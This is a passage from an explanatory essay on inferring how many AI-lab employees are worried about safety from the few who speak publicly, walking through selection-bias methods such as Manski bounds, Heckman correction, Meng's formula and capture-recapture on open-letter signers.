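The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k events when the average number is m:

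P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

The table applies it to k = 7.

| Worried employees | Speaking rate | Average number of critics (m) | Chance of exactly seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 7 | 14.9% |
| 300 | 7% | 21 | 0.027% |
| 300 | 2.33% | 7 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 2.33% | 2.33 | 0.72% |

If the outsider is sure that 7 percent of worried employees speak, seven critics are about 550 times as likely with 100 worried employees as with 300 (e¹⁴ ÷ 3⁷). But if 7 percent would speak when 100 are worried and 2.33 percent would speak when 300 are, seven critics are equally likely in both cases and don't help the outsider tell which number is right.

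Now suppose the outsider thinks both speaking rates are equally likely, regardless of how many employees are worried. Averaging the rows gives a 7.8 percent chance of seven critics with 100 worried employees and 7.5 percent with 300. The odds fall from 550:1 to about 1.05:1 because nearly all of the apparent evidence came from assuming that the speaking rate was known.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with injuries and diseases that doctors don't always report. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that reports alone give only the true number multiplied by the reporting rate, so the data can never rule out that every case was reported. Separating the two numbers takes outside information, such as knowing that reporting is complete in some places. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting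 in Count Data* (2018) corrected tuberculosis counts in Brazil by starting from an estimate of the reporting rate, and warned that the corrected counts would probably be wrong if that estimate was far off.

Nobody has a good estimate of the share of worried employees at a frontier lab who speak publicly, and borrowing a rate from elsewhere can give an impossible result. In the 2010 survey of US federal employees, 0.6 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing told the media. At that rate, seven public critics at a lab with 1,000 staff would imply about 1,170 worried employees.

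The speaking rate also varies within a lab and over time. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the most sought-after researchers have enormous leverage over their employers and are largely free to post what they like on X. The article appeared on 2 October, a day after OpenAI fired three employees and so signalled that its tolerance had limits. A speaking rate based on famous researchers in September would probably be too high for ordinary engineers in October.

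### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski's approach starts by assuming nothing about the people who stayed silent. Perhaps none of them is worried, or perhaps all of them are. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula, which for a lab becomes

critics ÷ staff ≤ prevalence ≤ (critics + silent employees) ÷ staff

In the hypothetical lab, seven people criticised the company, three praised it and 990 said nothing. The share of worried employees is therefore between 0.7 and 99.7 percent. The width of this range always equals the share of employees who said nothing, so a few dozen more statements would hardly narrow it.

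This method requires only a headcount and sincere speakers, and outsiders can roughly meet both requirements for some labs. But its answer is nearly useless. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later thought it gave values too large to be useful.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges:

| Assumption about the invented lab | Possible share of worried employees |
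|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 99.7% |
| The worried are at least as likely to speak as the contented | 0.7% to 70% |
| The worried are 5 to 50 times as likely to speak | 4% to 32% |
| The worried are exactly 21 times as likely to speak | 10% |
| The worried and the contented are equally likely to speak | 70% |

Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Even the mild assumption in the table's second row could be wrong at a lab that frightens its critics and puts satisfied employees on podcasts. A reader who treats resignation letters as typical relies on the assumption in the last row, that silent people have the same views as speakers. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible for data that did not come from an experiment.

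*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) discusses the similar problem of estimating how common something is when some people don't answer the survey. Its formula includes a number for how much the odds of a "yes" differ between people who answered and people who didn't. The answers contain no information about this number, so the best option is to try several values and see how much the result changes.

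A lab could narrow the range without such guesses by running an experiment. Suppose it invites a random half of its staff to a survey through the personnel department, and the other half through a university. In the first half, 60 percent reply and 10 percent of them are worried, so between 6 and 46 percent of that half are worried. In the second half, 50 percent reply and 40 percent of them are worried, so the range is 20 to 70 percent. Because the lab split its staff at random, both halves should contain about the same share of worried people, so the true share must be in both ranges, between 20 and 46 percent. Outsiders can't do this with resignation posts, because nobody assigned employees at random to conditions that made speaking easier or harder.

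### Weighting the speakers

If one kind of employee is less likely to speak, each one who does could count for more. In a well-designed survey, statisticians know each person's chance of being in the sample and give that person a weight of one divided by that chance, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples*, explain. Applied to a lab's speakers, this *inverse-probability weighting* gives

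prevalence = total weight of critical speakers ÷ total weight of all speakers

With the right weights, this method gives the correct answer in the invented lab. Six worried leavers spoke. Each had a 20 percent chance of speaking, so each has a weight of 5, and together they represent 30 people. The one worried current employee who spoke represents 70, and the three contented speakers represent 900. The estimate is therefore 100 worried employees out of 1,000. But these weights depend on how many worried employees there are, which is what the outsider was trying to find out.

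Outsiders can at least see who has left. Of the 120 leavers, seven spoke, so each gets a weight of about 17. Of the 880 people who stayed, three spoke, so each gets a weight of about 293. The estimate is then

(6 × 17.1 + 1 × 293.3) ÷ 1,000 = 40 percent

This estimate of 40 percent is better than the 70 percent in the raw statements but still four times too high. It also depends heavily on one current employee, who accounts for 29 of the 40 percentage points. If that person had stayed quiet, the estimate would have been 10 percent, which is right only by luck.

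*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) explains that, when people volunteer, the method requires volunteers and non-volunteers with the same measured characteristics to have the same views on average. Lab data don't meet this requirement, because worried leavers and contented leavers clearly speak at different rates, and a LinkedIn profile doesn't show who is worried.

Weighting also requires that everyone have some chance of speaking. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls this an idealisation, because most surveys include a few people who will practically never respond. Labs may have many such people, such as a senior employee who left with a mutual nondisparagement agreement or an engineer whose visa depends on the company. Weighting the statements of people who do speak can't correct for the missing views unless the two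 groups happen to think alike.

### Modelling the decision to speak

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for selection that depends on the views themselves. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) reviews his model, which has two equations. Suppose we could score each employee's worry from 0 to 10. One equation predicts this score, and the other predicts how willing the person is to speak:

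worry = a + b × characteristics + error

willingness = c + d × characteristics + g × Z + another error

Employees speak if their willingness is above zero, and we see worry scores only for those who do. An employee's worry and willingness can each differ from what their characteristics would predict, and Heckman assumed that these two errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, people who are more worried than predicted also tend to be more willing to speak than predicted.

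The correction takes two steps. Researchers first estimate w, each person's predicted willingness, from data on speakers and non-speakers. They then add a correction term to the equation for worry:

average worry of speakers = a + b × characteristics + ρ × σ × λ(w)

Here σ is the spread of the errors in worry, and λ(w) is the height of the bell curve at w divided by the area under it to the left of w. λ is 0.80 when half of a group speaks and 2.67 when 1 percent does. If 1 percent of a group speaks and σ is 2 points, the speakers will seem 1.6 points more worried than the whole group when ρ is 0.3, and 2.7 points more worried when ρ is 0.5.

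So the answer depends a lot on ρ, and estimating ρ well usually requires Z, a variable that affects whether people speak but not how worried they are. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's method can perform poorly without such a variable, and proposes models that rely on other assumptions instead. Nobody can fully test whether a variable meets this requirement, and according to *Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* (2019), the assumption that it does tends to stay hidden.

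The lack of a Z sometimes does little harm. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) tried a related correction on a US survey with and without a Z, which was how easily people could get online. If 80 percent of people had not responded, adding the Z would have changed the estimated correlation by at most 0.05, and the main conclusions held. But around 99 percent of people at a frontier lab don't speak publicly, so the correction relies much more on the assumed bell curve.

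A bad choice of variable can also make the estimate worse. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) studied methods that need the opposite kind of variable, one that is related to people's answers but does not itself affect whether they take part. These methods gave biased results in simulations where the variable did affect participation. In one of them, a simpler adjustment for all the measured characteristics was nearly unbiased.

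At a lab, Z might be whether an employee has passed the date when their first shares vest. Two people who joined a month apart probably have similar views, but the one whose shares have vested may be much freer to resign and speak. But very few people speak near any such date. Office location wouldn't work as Z, because staff in London and San Francisco may differ in how worried they are as well as in what the law lets them say.

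### Why a long list may not help

A list with hundreds of names looks more trustworthy than ten resignation posts. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far the average of any sample is from the truth:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between holding a view and being in the sample, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much people's views vary. ρ is close to zero in a random sample but can be much larger in a sample of volunteers.

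In the invented lab, f is 0.01 and σ is 0.3. Critics make up 70 percent of the speakers but only 10 percent of the staff, so the error is 0.6 and ρ is about 0.2. The ten people who spoke are a worse guide to the staff's views than one employee picked at random, who would typically give an error of 0.3.

Much smaller correlations also distort estimates. Suppose that 30 percent of a lab's 5,300 employees are worried, and that 12.3 percent of the worried sign a statement, compared with 9 percent of everyone else. About 530 people sign, 37 percent of whom are worried. The correlation between being worried and signing is only 0.05, but the signers give an estimate of the worried share that is only about as accurate as one from 44 randomly chosen employees. An organiser who wants to learn what the staff think would do better to pick 50 people at random and get an answer from all of them.

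The loss of accuracy is much greater in a large population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1 percent of eligible US voters) would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

A bigger sample also makes people more confident in a wrong answer, because the usual margin of error shrinks while the bias stays. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's approach to a 2024 presidential election poll, shows that if the correlation and the response rate stay the same, the range given by the margin of error is more likely to exclude the true value in larger samples. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes data quality, measured by ρ, as the only part of the formula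 an analyst can control.

Outsiders can't calculate ρ from a petition, because it lists only the people who signed. Pollsters can calculate it after an election by comparing their results with the votes. Lab employees don't hold a comparable vote, so Meng's formula can show how much error a guessed value of ρ would produce, but it can't correct the estimate. A protected survey could provide the benchmark.

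### Counting critics from overlapping lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If they mark 50 fish and a quarter of the second catch has marks, the lake probably contains about 200. This is *capture-recapture*, and the simplest version is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

population = first list × second list ÷ number on both

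Former OpenAI employees have signed enough public documents for a researcher to try this correction. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, twelve signed a court brief in April 2025 and nine signed an open letter later that month. The New York Post (2024) named five OpenAI signers of the Right to Warn letter.

| Lists compared | Signers | On both | Estimated number of potential signers |
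|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief and April 2025 letter | 12 and 9 | 5 | 22 |
| Right to Warn and April 2025 letter | 5 and 9 | 2 | 23 |
| Right to Warn and court brief | 5 and 12 | 4 | 15 |

The first two estimates look reassuringly similar. But the three lists contain 17 different names, so the estimate of 15 is already too low.

The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists, as *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes. OpenAI's former employees don't meet this condition, because more people left the company, and so joined the population, between June 2024 and April 2025.

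It also assumes that signing one document doesn't change how likely someone is to sign another. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) allows for differences in people's measured characteristics, but still requires some independence between the lists. Here the organisers knew one another, and people who have signed once are easy to ask again, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If people instead felt that one signature was enough, the estimate would be too large.

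Some people are also more outspoken than others. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences can bias the result in arbitrary ways. Suppose a lab has 100 critics. Twenty are outspoken and have a 50 percent chance of signing any letter, while the other 80 are cautious and have a 2.5 percent chance. Each of two letters will get about 12 signatures, and about five people will sign both. The formula then gives 29 critics, because it mostly counts the outspoken ones.

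Outsiders can't match anonymous signatures across letters. About half of the first 450 people to sign "We Will Not Be Divided" hid their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. If the signers agreed, the organisers of different letters could compare their lists in confidence and publish only the number of matches.

### Checks that don't need a model

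None of these methods can tell outsiders how many lab employees are worried. Simpler checks can still show which individual accounts deserve more belief.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different incentives. Coxon had left Anthropic without shares, while the colleagues who backed him still worked there and had more to lose. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI research vice president Aidan Clark had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark therefore wasn't reacting to the post, though both may have been reacting to the break-ins that summer.

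Suppose a witness would make a certain claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. If one such witness makes the claim, the evidence favours it by 4 to 1. If two make it independently, the evidence favours it by 16 to 1, but if the second is only repeating the first, the ratio stays at 4 to 1.

People at rival companies may also share an incentive. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic all signed "Pacing the Frontier", which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, according to akrolsmir. These competitors might all like an excuse for moving fast, or rules that would be harder for smaller companies to follow, even though they have little reason to coordinate a lie for one another's benefit.

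A statement against the speaker's interest is usually more believable. Todor Markov, who accused Sam Altman of lying to employees, told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if Musk's lawsuit succeeded. But he worked for a rival, so he also had an interest in criticizing OpenAI. The possible loss is some evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. It doesn't strengthen his argument that if Altman had lied about the exit contracts, he was probably lying about OpenAI's commitment to its charter.

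The same test applies to praise. A lab's recruiter has a reason to call it a good employer, so similar praise from someone who left for a competitor would be more convincing.

Outsiders can also compare people who left similar companies:

critics from A ÷ critics from B = (worried leavers from A ÷ worried leavers from B) × (speaking rate at A ÷ speaking rate at B)

If the two companies have similar contracts, equity rules and press coverage, their unhappy leavers may be about equally likely to speak publicly. If so, outsiders can compare the companies without knowing how likely that is. For example, eight public critics among 400 leavers from one lab and two among 100 from another are both 2%, which would give no reason to think that the first lab's leavers were unhappier.

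Comparing the number of public critics at different labs works badly for OpenAI and Anthropic before mid-2024, because OpenAI's exit contract put vested shares at risk and Anthropic's did not. Google is a poor match for either because its shares are publicly traded. The numbers are also small enough to vary a lot by chance. A lab that averages two critics a year will have none in 14 percent of years and four or more in another 14 percent, even if nothing at the lab changes.

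Outsiders can write down what they expect before new evidence appears. Coxon argued that pressure to race would lead labs to cut corners. Someone who agrees could predict a 70 percent chance that, within two years, a court document or an outside evaluator will show that a lab released a model without finishing a safety test it had promised. A sceptic might say 20 percent. One way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the evidence appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the evidence appears, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the sceptic scores 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.04.

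One prediction could prove right or wrong by luck, so a test would need many. The predictions should be about disclosures that will happen whether or not a critic wants them to, such as a trial or a scheduled report. Otherwise, an absence of evidence might only mean that nobody dared to leak it. The predictions should also be worded in advance, because almost any court record contains some passage that critics can call damning and the company can call reassuring.

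### Few critics and many silent colleagues

Companies sometimes have reason to stress how few people criticise them. In the invented lab, the critics were 0.7 percent of the staff, while 10 percent were worried. Counting only the critics would underestimate the number of worried employees by a factor of 14, and assuming that the whole staff resembled the speakers would overestimate it by a factor of 7.

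The number of critics hardly matters for a claim about a specific event if one of them has good evidence. The number is also a poor measure of their influence. Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. That suggests that a few employees can affect what a company does, but not that most of their colleagues agree with them.

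Silent employees are even easier to misread. A company may take their silence as consent, and critics may take it as fear, but when hardly anyone speaks, learning that a particular person was silent should barely change one's opinion of what they think. In the invented lab, 93 of the 990 people who said nothing publicly were worried, so the chance that a silent employee was worried was 9.4 percent, compared with 10 percent for the staff as a whole. If 300 employees had been worried and seven of them had spoken, the chance would have been 29.6 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole staff.

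Employees also have trouble interpreting their colleagues' silence. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, as akrolsmir records. This would have been a weak reason to sign if everyone had already known where their colleagues stood.

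Silence is better evidence of contentment when worried people usually speak. If the invented lab had a trusted channel that 80 of its 100 worried employees used, only about 2 percent of those who stayed silent would be worried. To show that fear explains silence, outsiders would need to see more people speak when the risk falls, as happened on Glassdoor after three states limited gag clauses.
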